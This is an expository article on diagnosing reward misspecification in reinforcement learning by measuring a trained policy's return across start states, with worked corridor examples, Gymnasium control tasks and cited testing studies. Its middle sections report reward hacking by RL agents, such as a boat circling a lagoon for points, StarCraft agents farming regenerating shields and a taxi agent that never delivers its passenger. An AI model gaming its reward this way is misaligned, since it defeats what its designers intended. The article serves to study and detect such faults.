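# Diagnosing reward misspecification in reinforcement learning from policy performance across initial conditions

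## What the return depends on, and what it means for a task to be well specified

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high total reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. A designer writes the formula for it, such as one point for every moment that a robot stays upright. Sometimes the behaviour that earns the highest total is not the behaviour the designer wanted, which researchers call reward misspecification. It is easy to miss because practitioners usually judge a trained agent by its average total over many runs, and an agent that exploits a bad formula may score very well. Calculating a separate average for each starting situation gives them more evidence.

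There is no established method or standard set of tests for diagnosing reward misspecification from a policy's performance across initial conditions. The diagnostics come from several fields. Research on testing trained policies provides ways to search for initial conditions that lead to failure. Research on reward design provides theory and cautionary examples. Control theory often makes it possible to determine the best performance any controller could achieve on a simple physical system.

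### States, policies and returns

Most of the theory uses one model, the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a start distribution. The start distribution gives the probability that an episode (one run) begins in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

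A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general it may use the whole history of the episode and may toss coins, but the simplest kind assigns one fixed action to each state. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its undiscounted value. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, explains that the discount also works like a chance of 1 − γ that the episode stops after each step. The effective planning horizon is then 1/(1 − γ) steps, or ten steps for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99.

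The value function of a policy, v(s), is the expected return when the episode starts in state s and the policy picks every action. The policy's return profile is the plot of v(s) against the start state. One can also plot expected return against an environment parameter, which is a quantity that stays fixed during an episode and affects the physics or layout, such as gravity or the position of a goal.

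A small example will do for most of what follows. Take a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a door at each end. The agent steps left or right, each step costs 1, and the episode ends when the agent walks out through a door. Let γ be 0.9. An agent that starts in cell 3 and keeps walking left needs three steps, so its return is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71. The same arithmetic gives the profiles of three policies:

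| Start | Always left | Always right | Nearest door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | −1 | −3.439 | −1 |
| Cell 2 | −1.9 | −2.71 | −1.9 |
| Cell 3 | −2.71 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Cell 4 | −3.439 | −1 | −1 |
| Average, all starts equally likely | −2.262 | −2.262 | −1.45 |

The bottom row is an instance of a general identity, which Grand-Clément derives by conditioning on the first state of the episode:

average return = Σ p₀(s) · v(s)

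Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The average return is just the value function weighted by the start distribution. "Always left" and "always right" have opposite profiles but the same average, so the average alone can't distinguish them. But if 70% of episodes start in cell 1 and 10% in each of the others, "always left" averages −1.50 and "always right" −2.97. If 70% start in cell 4 instead, the two averages swap, even though neither policy has changed.

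### One policy can be best from every start

A finite discounted problem always has a policy that is optimal for every initial state, even though the ranking of policies can change with the start distribution. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) remarks that the existence of such a policy is not evident beforehand. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, credit the proof to Bellman and Dreyfus in 1959, and Grand-Clément gives a modern version in which the policy needs neither memory nor randomness.

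The argument runs through the Bellman equation. Write v*(s) for the optimal value, the highest expected return that any policy can get from s. Then

v*(s) = max over actions a of the expected value of [r + γ·v*(next state)]

This system of equations has exactly one solution, and a policy that takes a maximising action in every state attains it. The start distribution does not appear in the equations. A good choice in cell 1 does not require a worse one in cell 4, because the policy can set its action in each cell separately. In the corridor, this policy is "nearest door", and no other policy achieves a higher return from any cell.

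A poor return from a start outside the training distribution is weak evidence against the reward, because training may never have reached the states involved. If every episode starts in cell 1, "always left" has the best possible average, −1, and its long walk from cell 4 doesn't affect it. Skalse and Abate (2024) show formally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can maximise the average return while taking bad actions in states that it visits with probability zero. But if the start distribution gives every state some weight, Grand-Clément notes, a policy that is optimal on average is optimal from every state.

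The other qualification is that real policies are rarely tables with one free entry per state. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so improving the policy in one region can make it worse in another, and the network may be unable to represent the policy that is best from every start. Naik and colleagues point out that value functions only partly order the policies that remain, because each of two imperfect policies may be better in some states. Choosing between them requires weighting the states. Their own conclusion is about continuing tasks, which have no episodes, and they recommend replacing the discounted objective in those tasks with average reward per step. In episodic tasks, the expected sum of rewards, averaged over starts, provides the objective. This makes the start distribution part of the task specification, whether or not anyone chose it with that in mind.

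### When the written reward misses the task

All of this takes the reward as given, but the designer has a task in mind before writing a reward function. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses one reward function for the designer's actual preferences and another, the proxy, for what the agent optimises. Reward misspecification occurs when the best policies under the proxy do not do what the designer intended. Not every difference between the two functions is misspecification. For example, *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates the result that potential-based shaping, which adds a particular kind of bonus to the reward, does not change the optimal policy.

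Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define precisely what a good reward must achieve. One way they state a task is as a set of acceptable policies. A reward realises the task if every acceptable policy has the highest possible return from the start state and every other policy has a lower return. For some tasks, no reward can do this. In one of their examples, there are two states with two actions each, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes the fourth optimal. A reward can meet a looser standard in this example, where acceptable policies may differ in return as long as they all have a higher return than the unacceptable one. But they prove that other tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current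 state, the action and the next state, so a reward can be misspecified even when its designer was careful.

Their criterion applies to a single start state, so a reward can meet it from some starts and fail it from others. Suppose the designer of the corridor wanted the agent to leave by the right-hand door, because the left one opens onto a building site, but forgot to put that into the reward. The written reward realises the task from cells 3 and 4, where the shortest way out is through the right-hand door, but not from cells 1 and 2. The optimal policy therefore leaves by the wrong door in half of all episodes, yet its return profile (−1, −1.9, −1.9, −1) is symmetrical, so the returns don't show the fault. Finding it requires a record of which door the agent used. That record is a success measure, meaning a test of whether the agent did the intended task that doesn't use the training reward.

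### When the setup is at fault

A reward can be reasonable even when the task setup is wrong. The task setup is everything else that defines the problem: the start distribution, the time limit, the rules that end an episode, what the agent observes, the discount, and the simulator.

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) shows that changing the discount alone can change an agent's behavior. In a simulated taxi task, the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Each step has a reward of −1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, and turns carry a small extra penalty. White kept these rewards fixed and let the discount vary between transitions. With a discount of 0.1 at the moment of pickup, the agent approached the passenger facing a convenient direction for the onward trip and finished with a total of −7.7. With a discount of zero at pickup,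 nothing after that moment counted, so the agent made fewer turns before pickup and more afterwards, finishing with −8. In the third version, the discount was zero whenever the taxi was at the pickup point with the passenger aboard. The agent never delivered the passenger and kept driving back to the pickup point, because each visit removed the penalties for the rest of the journey from the return.

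*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider set of cases, collecting 26 anecdotes from machine-learning researchers about surprising behaviour. The paper divides reward hacking, where an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, into two overlapping groups. In one group, the reward signal is flawed, and the remedy is to change what earns reward. In the other, the environment is insufficiently constrained, and the remedy is to fix its bugs and enforce rules that the designers left unstated.

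Both happened in one benchmark, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including their shields, which some units can regrow. This reward was flawed because agents could earn more by letting the shields recover and hitting them again than by killing the units, and they learned to do so. In earlier experiments without this damage bonus, the agents had learned to move their units outside the area where the simulator let agents control them. The game's built-in opponent program then took over and fought competently on the agents' behalf. The reward was fine in that case, and the designers fixed the boundary.

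Dharna and colleagues concede that the line between the groups is fuzzy. They write that the StarCraft behaviour would have gone into the other group if the designers had added a penalty for leaving the area. The classification therefore depends on the repair as much as on the cause. The hide-and-seek agents in their collection are a mixed case. Hiders in an unbounded arena grabbed a wall and ran away behind it for ever, and the researchers responded by adding both boundary walls and a penalty for straying.

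The boat-racing example is more relevant to return profiles. The agent in *CoastRunners* received the game's score as its reward. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three reappearing targets indefinitely, and it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. With a different arrangement of targets, or no lagoon, the same reward would probably have led the agent to race. Whether a reward is misspecified thus depends on the environment, which is a reason to test more than one starting state and more than one layout. The collection consists of anecdotes that people found surprising enough to report, so it is good evidence that these faults occur but doesn't show how often they do.

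### Four explanations for a low or odd return

A return that looks wrong from some start has four possible explanations: the reward is wrong, the setup is faulty, the agent has learned badly, or the start is hard for any policy. All four can occur in the corridor.

Under "nearest door", the return is −1.9 from cell 3 and −1 from cell 4. The return from cell 3 is lower only because that cell is further from a door. Under "always left", the return from cell 4 is −3.439, although −1 was possible. If training included many episodes from cell 4, the agent has learned badly. If the agent cannot observe which cell it is in, a rule that picks one action for each observation must pick the same direction everywhere. Returns from one half of the corridor will then be poor however long training lasts, and the fault lies in the setup. In the "odd" case, the reward is wrong. The agent leaves cell 1 by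 the forbidden door and still gets −1, the best possible return, so the return alone does not reveal the problem.

The shortfall is the optimal value minus the policy's return from the same start. Dharna and colleagues, like much of the literature, call this regret. For "always left" it is 0, 0, 0.81 and 2.439 across the four cells. Unlike the raw return, the shortfall adjusts for the difficulty of the start. However, a large shortfall does not show whether learning or setup caused it, and the shortfall can be zero even when the reward is thoroughly wrong.

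More than one of these explanations can apply at once, and different causes can produce the same behaviour. In the teaching tool *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), an agent walks into a pit in two versions of a small grid, in one because it learned poorly and in the other because the reward made the pit optimal. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the agent's behaviour with the optimal policy.

### Three standard control tasks

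For larger examples, Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's library of reinforcement-learning environments, includes three suitable tasks that readers can run themselves. Gymnasium distinguishes termination, where the task's own rules end an episode, from truncation, where a time limit ends it. A learning algorithm should expect no further reward after termination but should still estimate future reward after truncation. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a large amount of tutorial code got this wrong because documentation on this point was missing.

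| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Continuous mountain car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | −(θ² + 0.1·θ̇² + 0.001·torque²) | +1, including the last step | −0.1·action², plus 100 on reaching the goal |
| Start | Angle anywhere on the circle, angular velocity within ±1 | All four state variables within ±0.05 | Position from −0.6 to −0.4, velocity 0 |
| Termination | None | Pole beyond ±12° or cart beyond ±2.4 | Position 0.45 or more |
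| Truncation | 200 steps | 500 steps | 999 steps |
| Undiscounted return | Between −3,255 and 0 | At most 500 | Between −99.9 and 100 |

In the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, the agent applies a torque of at most 2 to swing a hanging rod upright and hold it there. The angle θ is zero at the top, and θ̇ is the angular velocity. The reward for each step is between −16.27 and 0. The return depends heavily on the starting state. A rod that begins upright and motionless can score 0, while one that begins hanging straight down loses π², about 9.87, on the first step whatever the policy does. If it stays there, the episode's return is about −1,974. Gravity is an adjustable argument, 10 by default, so the task is convenient for profiles over an environment parameter.

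In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The registered threshold for good performance is 475. Any policy that keeps the pole up for the full 500 steps scores exactly 500, so a good policy has a flat profile across starts. The default starts also cover a narrow range. They reach an angle of 0.05 radians, which is less than a quarter of the way to the 12° limit, and a position of 0.05, which is about 2% of the way to the edge of the track. An optional alternative reward gives 0 on every step and −1 on the step that ends in failure. Without a discount, a fall at step 10 and a fall at step 490 both score −1. With γ = 0.99 they score about −0.91 and −0.007, so under this reward only the discount favours a later fall over an earlier one.

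In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. At each step its velocity changes by 0.0015 × action − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position), with the action between −1 and 1. On the steepest part of the slope, gravity is therefore stronger than the engine at full power, so the car has to rock back and forth to gather speed. Full power reduces the return by 0.1 per step, so a car that reaches the goal after N steps at full power has a return of 100 − 0.1N, which is still positive at the 999-step time limit. A car that never uses its engine has a return of 0, which is higher than the −99.9 of a car that runs at full power for 999 steps and fails. All three tasks let the user change the range of start states when an episode is reset, so measuring a return profile requires no change to the simulator.

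## Choosing start states and measuring the return from each

Measuring a return profile takes six steps:

1. Fix the policy.
2. Choose the range of start states and remove any that are physically impossible.
3. Pick starts from that range with a grid, a random sample or a search for the worst.
4. Run enough episodes from each start.
5. Record the return, the success measure and how each episode ended.
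6. Plot return and success against the start state, with confidence intervals.

### Fixing the policy and the range of starts

A profile describes a single policy, so training has to stop before measurement begins. Training logs already hold a start and an outcome for thousands of episodes, but earlier versions of the policy produced most of those outcomes. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 4,547 logged configurations of a simulated parking task with the finished agent, and the outcome changed in 91 of them. Of these, 71 changed from failure to success, which was well over half of the logged failures, and 20 changed from success to failure.

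Many algorithms train a policy that draws its actions at random, and the tester can either keep the randomness or always take the average action. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) reports that a simple policy for making a simulated cheetah run scored 3,810 with random actions and 4,149 with average ones. Either choice is fine as long as the tester uses the same one for every start state.

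The range of start states should cover the training distribution and extend somewhat beyond it. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set the initial configuration and change nothing after the agent's first action, so the rest of the episode is authentic. Some starting configurations are invalid, for example because two objects overlap. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, drew 500 starts and kept the 437 that passed a validity check. The researchers fixed the check before the evaluation and used no policy in it, so nobody could discard a start because a favoured policy had failed there. Every policy then ran from the same starts.

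Random resets can also leave out states that matter. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains a recovery policy that takes over when a robot gets into trouble, and tests it from randomised poses. The designer chooses those poses, but the robot can end up in others while learning, including face-down poses that the resets exclude. Using states saved from the middle of real episodes as extra starts would help fill this gap.

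Recording how an episode ended is as important as recording its return. In cart-pole, a return of 300 can mean that the pole fell or that the cart left the track. Simulator faults need their own label. In *FailPoint-X*, 51 of the 437 valid starts were unstable when the robot did nothing for 20 steps, and no policy succeeded from any of them. Without that label, they would look like very hard starts in a plot of success rates.

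### Grid, random sample or search

A grid is the best choice when the start has one or two dimensions, because it shows the shape of the profile. For the pendulum, 41 angles and 21 velocities make 861 starts, which a laptop can run quickly. The number of starts grows fast with the number of dimensions. Ten values for each of cart-pole's four state variables make 10,000 starts. One of Xu and colleagues' tasks uses a simulated humanoid whose initial joint state has 47 numbers, and just two values for each would make about 140 trillion starts.

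A random sample of start states works in any number of dimensions. If it comes from the start distribution, the sample's mean return is an unbiased estimate of the average return. But random sampling is poor at finding rare failures. If 1% of starts fail, 100 random starts include no failures with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. It takes about 300 starts to reduce that probability to 5%.

Lin and colleagues place each new start in the largest gap left by the earlier ones, a scheme between a grid and a random sample. If a start variable runs from 0 to 1 and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next value is 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, and the one after that is 0.5. The tester can also begin with values that make the task hard, such as a high initial velocity in cart-pole. Compared with random testing, the method reduced the testing needed to find a first failure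 by more than half. Some of the failures they found filled whole blocks of the start space, while others were isolated points. Knowing which starts are hard helps the tester find the blocks but not the isolated points, which require even coverage.

Searching for the worst start state makes sense when the question is whether any bad one exists. The usual method is to run the policy from some start states, keep those with the lowest returns, vary them and repeat. This works only if the return differs between starts. Lin and colleagues point out that all successful cart-pole episodes have the same return, so the reward cannot guide the search until it finds a failure.

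A search for start states can also leave the reward out of its criterion. *REACT* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024) evolves a small, varied set of starts, favouring those whose episodes cover unusual states or in which the policy is unsure of its action. In an 11 × 11 grid world, random starts mostly gave high returns, while the evolved starts gave a wider range and included some from which the agent never reached the target. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the random set was only the first generation and the evolved set came from 40 generations of trials. Leaving out the reward is still useful for diagnosing misspecification, because a misspecified reward may give high returns to bad behaviour.

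If running each episode takes a lot of time or compute, a learned model can screen candidate configurations first. Xu and colleagues train a model on the agent's log to predict how an episode would unfold from a given configuration, then run only the configurations that seem most likely to produce failures in the simulator. For the same number of simulator runs, their best combinations of model and search found 22% to 79% more new failures on average than the strongest alternatives, depending on the task.

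Start states found by a search are a biased sample, so the average return shouldn't include them. A sensible approach is to use a random sample to estimate the average, a grid to make the plot, and a search to find the worst case.

### How many episodes each start needs

Success rates from a few episodes are very rough. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval. For k successes in n episodes, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its endpoints are

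[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For nine successes in ten, the centre is (0.9 + 0.192)/1.384 = 0.79 and the half-width is 0.19, so the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.98. Even ten successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of 0.72. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task. With 100 episodes, the margin is about ±10 percentage points when the rate is near 50%.

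Comparing two starts takes more episodes than measuring one. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), telling a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 independent episodes from each start, at 5% significance and 80% power. By a similar calculation, about 15 episodes from each are enough to tell 0.95 from 0.5. It is therefore reasonable to scan the whole range with 15 or 20 episodes per start and spend the remaining budget where the profile seems to change. According to the survey, trials may also be correlated, for instance because they share a setup or an operator, which reduces the effective number of episodes.

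The 95% interval for a mean return is roughly the mean ± 1.96·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the returns and n is the number of episodes. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) reports a mean return of −149 and a standard deviation of 86 over 100 episodes for a neural network pendulum controller, which gives an interval of ±17. Narrowing it to ±5 would take (1.96 × 86/5)², or about 1,140 episodes.

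Those episodes should all have different starts. The total variance of the return is the variance of v(s) between starts plus the average variance among episodes from the same start. In this example the simulator and the network are deterministic, so a second episode from the same start gives the same return, and the whole standard deviation of 86 comes from differences between starts. Repeating a start is useful only if the policy, the simulator or the observations are random.

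If a profile covers 100 starts with 95% intervals, about five of the intervals will miss the true value by chance. The lowest point on a noisy profile is also likely to underestimate the true return from that start. Before explaining a dip, one should run that start again with fresh random numbers.

Plots also need to make clear what their error bars represent. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) plots a distribution of plausible success rates for each task. With s successes in n episodes and a uniform prior over rates, this is the Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution. It reflects only the uncertainty from running a limited number of episodes, so it narrows as episodes accumulate. It does not measure the spread between tasks or between starts, which a start-by-start plot shows directly.

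### Variation between training seeds

Two agents trained with the same reward and setup but different random seeds can end up with different policies, and testing only one agent will not reveal this, no matter how many episodes are run. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of robot policies, therefore uses separate sets of seeds for training and for the initial state of each test episode. *muPRL* (2024), which inserts faults into reinforcement-learning programs to see whether tests catch them, trains ten agents for each combination of task and algorithm.

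The number of agents limits what can be inferred about the reward from a profile. Ten agents with 300 episodes each provide 3,000 episodes, but only ten independent training results. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, each of the ten trials behind a success rate is a complete run of task generation and training, so the interval from 0.60 to 0.98 describes how reliably the whole process works.

Drawing one line per agent is better than drawing a single average. If each of ten agents fails in a different small region, the average shows only a mild decline everywhere, which hides the individual failures. A dip in only one agent's profile suggests that this agent learned badly, while a dip at the same start in all ten profiles probably comes from something the agents share, such as the reward, the setup, the learning algorithm or the difficulty of the start.

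### Starts the agent could reach and starts it could not

When a policy earns a poor return from a start state outside the training distribution, how strongly this suggests a misspecified reward depends on whether the agent could have reached that state.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by whether and how an agent can reach them. On-policy states are those the trained policy visits with more than negligible probability from its usual starts. Off-policy states are those it does not normally visit but some other policy could. Unreachable states are valid states of the task that no policy can reach from the training starts. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, define reachability similarly. They count a state as reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it with non-zero probability.

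Suppose that every training episode in the corridor begins in cell 1 and the trained agent immediately leaves by the left-hand door. Cell 1 is on-policy, and cells 2 to 4 are off-policy because the agent could reach them by walking right but doesn't. Witty and colleagues illustrate unreachable states with a grid in which every move goes one column to the right, either straight or diagonally. An agent that starts halfway up the left side can never reach the top left corner, even though the corner is a valid start state from which it could reach the goal. Weltevrede and colleagues use background colour as an example, because no action can change it. States with a new value of an environment parameter that stayed fixed throughout training, such as gravity, are unreachable for the same reason.

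A start state can be familiar to the agent even if it lies outside the distribution of training starts. Pendulum episodes begin with an angular velocity between −1 and 1, but the rod often swings through the bottom much faster than that on its way up. A test start at the bottom with a velocity of 5 is therefore close to states the agent has visited many times, so lack of practice is not a good explanation for a poor return there.

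More exploration may fix poor returns from reachable starts that the agent rarely visits. Training gives the agent no direct experience of unreachable starts, so its return from them depends on how the network generalises. Weltevrede and colleagues found that training from a wider range of states can help even with unreachable starts. They trained agents to walk to the centre of a cross-shaped grid from four starts, each with its own background colour. Along the best routes the colour predicted the right action perfectly, and an ordinary agent failed when the colour was new. Their method began each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, so the agent had to act well from many more positions. Colour was then no longer a reliable cue, and the agent coped with new colours. Both agents had the same reward, so the reward did not cause the ordinary agent's failure.

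### Early tests with wider starts

Three studies from 2017 and 2018 showed that a high-scoring policy could be competent in only a narrow range of situations. Rajeswaran and colleagues studied the simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots that were then standard benchmarks. Every episode began in almost the same pose, and in most tasks it ended when the robot fell. The trained walker walked well from an upright start, but a small push made it fall, and it could not get up. The swimmer could not turn once something had changed its heading.

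They then removed the termination rules and widened the range of start states, so that the walker sometimes began lying on the ground. To compare training conditions, they pushed the walker and the hopper for half a second, rotated the swimmer by up to 90°, and measured how far each travelled. Agents trained from diverse starts did best, although training had never included pushes. The new starts also required new rewards. A swimmer that always faces the right way needs a reward only for speed, but once its heading varies, the reward also has to include direction, so they added a term for it. In their view, the researcher has to design both the start distribution and the reward.

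Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, varied how many different starts an agent trained on and how far the test starts lay outside the usual range. They call the number of training starts the number of "training seeds", which is easy to confuse with repeated training runs. In one task, a robot arm throws a ball at a goal. To widen the test range, they multiplied each initial state by a factor of up to 100. The mean returns over 100 test starts were:

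| Training starts | Usual range | Factor 20 | Factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

Increasing the number of training starts from one to five raised performance by 48 points, while widening the range a hundredfold lowered it by 9 to 17 points, with the largest drop for agents with ten training starts. In this task, variety in training mattered much more than distance from the training range. The number of starts needed to close the gap between training and test performance depended on the task. Standard cart-pole had no gap even with one training start, while a version of the throwing task with five possible goals still had a gap with 100.

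Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on corrupted rewards. They divided the angle of the cart-pole into three bins and, with a chosen probability, multiplied the reward in each bin by a random number between −1 and 1, which differed from one start to another. Agents trained from a single start learned the corrupted reward, but those trained from 100 starts still did well under the original reward until every bin was corrupted. The researchers explain that any positive reward in cart-pole encourages the agent to prolong the episode, as the original reward does. Good behaviour in cart-pole is therefore weak evidence that its reward is right.

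Witty and colleagues tested agents on *Amidar*, a video game in which the player earns points by tracing line segments on a board while avoiding enemies. They built their own version so they could edit the board before play. They created off-policy starts by letting the agent play and then forcing 10 or 20 random actions, or by having it take over a game that a person or a different agent had begun. They created unreachable starts by removing or shifting enemies, adding a segment, filling in up to four segments, or moving the player.

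The agent did worst when segments were already filled in or the player began somewhere new. It often stood still until the episode ended, tracing no segments. In one case, filling in one segment cut the score by a factor of ten, even though the change left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. The network also overestimated its future reward from off-policy and unreachable states, while its errors from normal starts were small and centred on zero. Comparing the predicted return with the measured one can therefore flag unfamiliar starts even when the optimal value is unknown.

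To check whether the new starts were simply harder, they trained separate agents on each kind of modified board. Agents trained with filled segments reached 77% of the normal score, and those trained with random player positions reached 90%, so most of the loss was avoidable. An agent trained with enemies removed reached only 14%, even though fewer enemies should make the game easier. A specially trained agent's score is a lower bound on the return possible from a start, and it can be far below the best possible return.

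### A pendulum whose average return hides its failures

Cyranka and colleagues looked for bad starts in two small control tasks, the Gymnasium pendulum and a cart-pole in which the agent must first swing the pole up. For each task they trained a deep neural network and derived simpler controllers from it. One was a small network trained to copy the large one, and others were short formulas fitted to the large network's behaviour and then tuned for a high average return. For the pendulum, they also tested a formula that Landajuela and colleagues published in 2021.

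They ran each controller under two integrators, the rules a simulator uses to advance the physics by one time step. Training used the semi-implicit Euler method, which updates the velocity first and then moves the angle with the new velocity. The explicit Euler method moves the angle with the old velocity. Both approximate the same equations of motion. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, the pendulum results over 100 episodes of 200 steps were:

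| Controller | Training integrator (mean ± standard deviation) | Explicit Euler (mean ± standard deviation) | Mean gap from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 ± 86 | −138 ± 77 | 18 |
| Published formula | −150 ± 87 | −703 ± 445 | 577 |
| Small network, 10 neurons | −157 ± 99 | −304 ± 308 | 188 |
| Their formula, tuned by evolution | −165 ± 113 | −659 ± 461 | 538 |
| Their formula, tuned by gradient | −207 ± 183 | −604 ± 490 | 479 |

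Under the training integrator, the mean returns of the deep network and the published formula differ by 1 point, with a standard error of about 12, so the two are statistically indistinguishable. Switching to explicit Euler lowers the formula's mean return by more than 550 points but doesn't lower the network's. The reward is the same for every combination of policy and integrator, so it can't explain this difference. The integrator, which did change, is part of the task setup.

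They also halved the time step, and part of the apparent loss from this is an artefact. The same motion then takes twice as many steps, each with its own penalty, so the return should roughly double. The deep network's mean return went from −149 to −298, and the published formula's went from −150 to −318 under the semi-implicit method, so neither performed much worse.

Cyranka and colleagues searched for the worst starts with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples candidate starts, keeps those with the highest total penalty, and moves and reshapes the sampling distribution around them. For the pendulum, the penalty was the negative of the reward. They ran several searches per controller with episodes of 1,000 steps, ranked the results, and looked near each one for a periodic orbit, a motion that repeats. They then used interval arithmetic to try to prove that the orbit exists. This method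 replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value, so rounding errors can't produce a false result.

They proved that, with the published formula under explicit Euler, the pendulum can spin endlessly, going round once every 28 steps with a reward that never rises above −0.64. The worst return they found for the formula under this integrator was −5,391. Under the training integrator, the worst returns were −874 for the published formula, −927 for the small network and −426 for the deep network.

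One of their own formulas did far worse than that even under the training integrator, with a return of −9,869.6. The pendulum hung straight down without moving for all 1,000 steps. In that position (θ = π) with no torque, the reward is −π² per step, which adds up to −1,000π² = −9,869.6. The formula never moves the pendulum because every term contains either sin θ or the angular velocity, and both are zero when it hangs still. The controller therefore applies no torque, and gravity exerts none either.

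This start lies within the default start distribution, which covers the full circle, but a random sample has practically no chance of landing on it exactly. The controller recovers from starts very close to it. For one of their two formulas of this form, they list starts that match the hanging position to five decimal places, and from one of these the rod is upright after about 11 seconds, with a return of −1,409. The failure is at an isolated point, which a tester could find by setting the formula's torque to zero and solving for the angle, or by including θ = π in a grid.

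It is also a fault of the controller. The reward is lower for hanging still than for almost anything else the rod could do at low speed. The deep network's worst known return over the same number of steps is −426. If the search found that network's worst start, the formula's return from the hanging position is at least 9,443 lower than the network's would be from there.

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that robustness increases with the number of parameters in the controller. The ordering in the table fits this, but the evidence is weak because the deep network is the best checkpoint from its training. Without results from several training seeds, it is hard to know how typical that checkpoint is.

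### When the return cannot guide the search

In the cart-pole swing-up task, the reward at each step is cos θ, which is 1 when the pole is upright. The reward doesn't depend on the cart's position. The requirement to stay on the track comes from a rule that ends the episode if the cart goes too far. Cyranka and colleagues turned this rule off for their search so they could follow bad motions for 2,000 steps.

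Without the rule, a search for low returns would pass over a controller that holds the pole up while the cart runs away, because that behaviour earns nearly the maximum. They therefore changed the penalty to

−cos θ + 0.5 × (pole's angular velocity)² + 0.5 × (cart's velocity)²

With this penalty, they found such a case. Under the semi-implicit integrator, one of their formulas holds the pole at about 0.01 radians while the cart keeps accelerating away. Holding that angle for 2,000 steps would earn 1,999.9 out of 2,000 under the original reward. The new penalty totals 37,746, which implies a typical cart speed of about 6 units per second if the pole is upright nearly all the time. The track extends only 2.4 units to either side. For the deep network, the worst start in the same search had a total penalty of −306 and led to small oscillations.

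The extra terms worked because Cyranka and colleagues already suspected that a moving cart was a way to fail. A tester who doesn't suspect a particular failure could search for variety, as Altmann and colleagues do, or use metamorphic tests, which check whether related starts lead to behaviour that is related in the expected way.

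## Working out what the returns should look like

In the pendulum study, the deep network did better than the formulas, but its returns alone don't show how close it came to the best possible controller. To judge that, we need an expected profile, which gives the optimal value from each start, calculated from the written reward and the dynamics without using the trained policy. Dynamic programming can compute this profile for small or discretised tasks, and a few tasks have an exact formula for it. For other tasks, the range of the reward at least gives bounds on the optimal values.

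### Dynamic programming and bounds

Dynamic programming solves the Bellman equation by repeated substitution. In the corridor, all four cells start with a value of 0. Each pass replaces every cell's value with the higher of the values of its two moves, where a move's value is −1 plus 0.9 times the current value of wherever it leads (0 for a door). After one pass, every cell has the value −1. After two, cells 2 and 3 have −1.9 and the outer cells still have −1. A third pass changes nothing, so the optimal profile is (−1, −1.9, −1.9, −1).

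The pendulum has a continuous state, so the tester lays a grid over angle and velocity and interpolates between grid points. With 201 angles, 201 velocities and 21 torques, each pass takes about 850,000 evaluations, which a laptop can handle easily. Interpolation introduces errors, and repeating the calculation with half the spacing shows roughly how large they are. The same resolution for cart-pole's four variables would need 1.6 billion grid points, so its grid has to be much coarser.

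A rough estimate of the optimal return can be enough. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Trying to move towards the goal brings the agent about 0.8 squares closer on average, so the optimal value is about −distance/0.8, or −22.5 from 18 squares away. An agent that averages −45 from there is taking about twice as long as it should.

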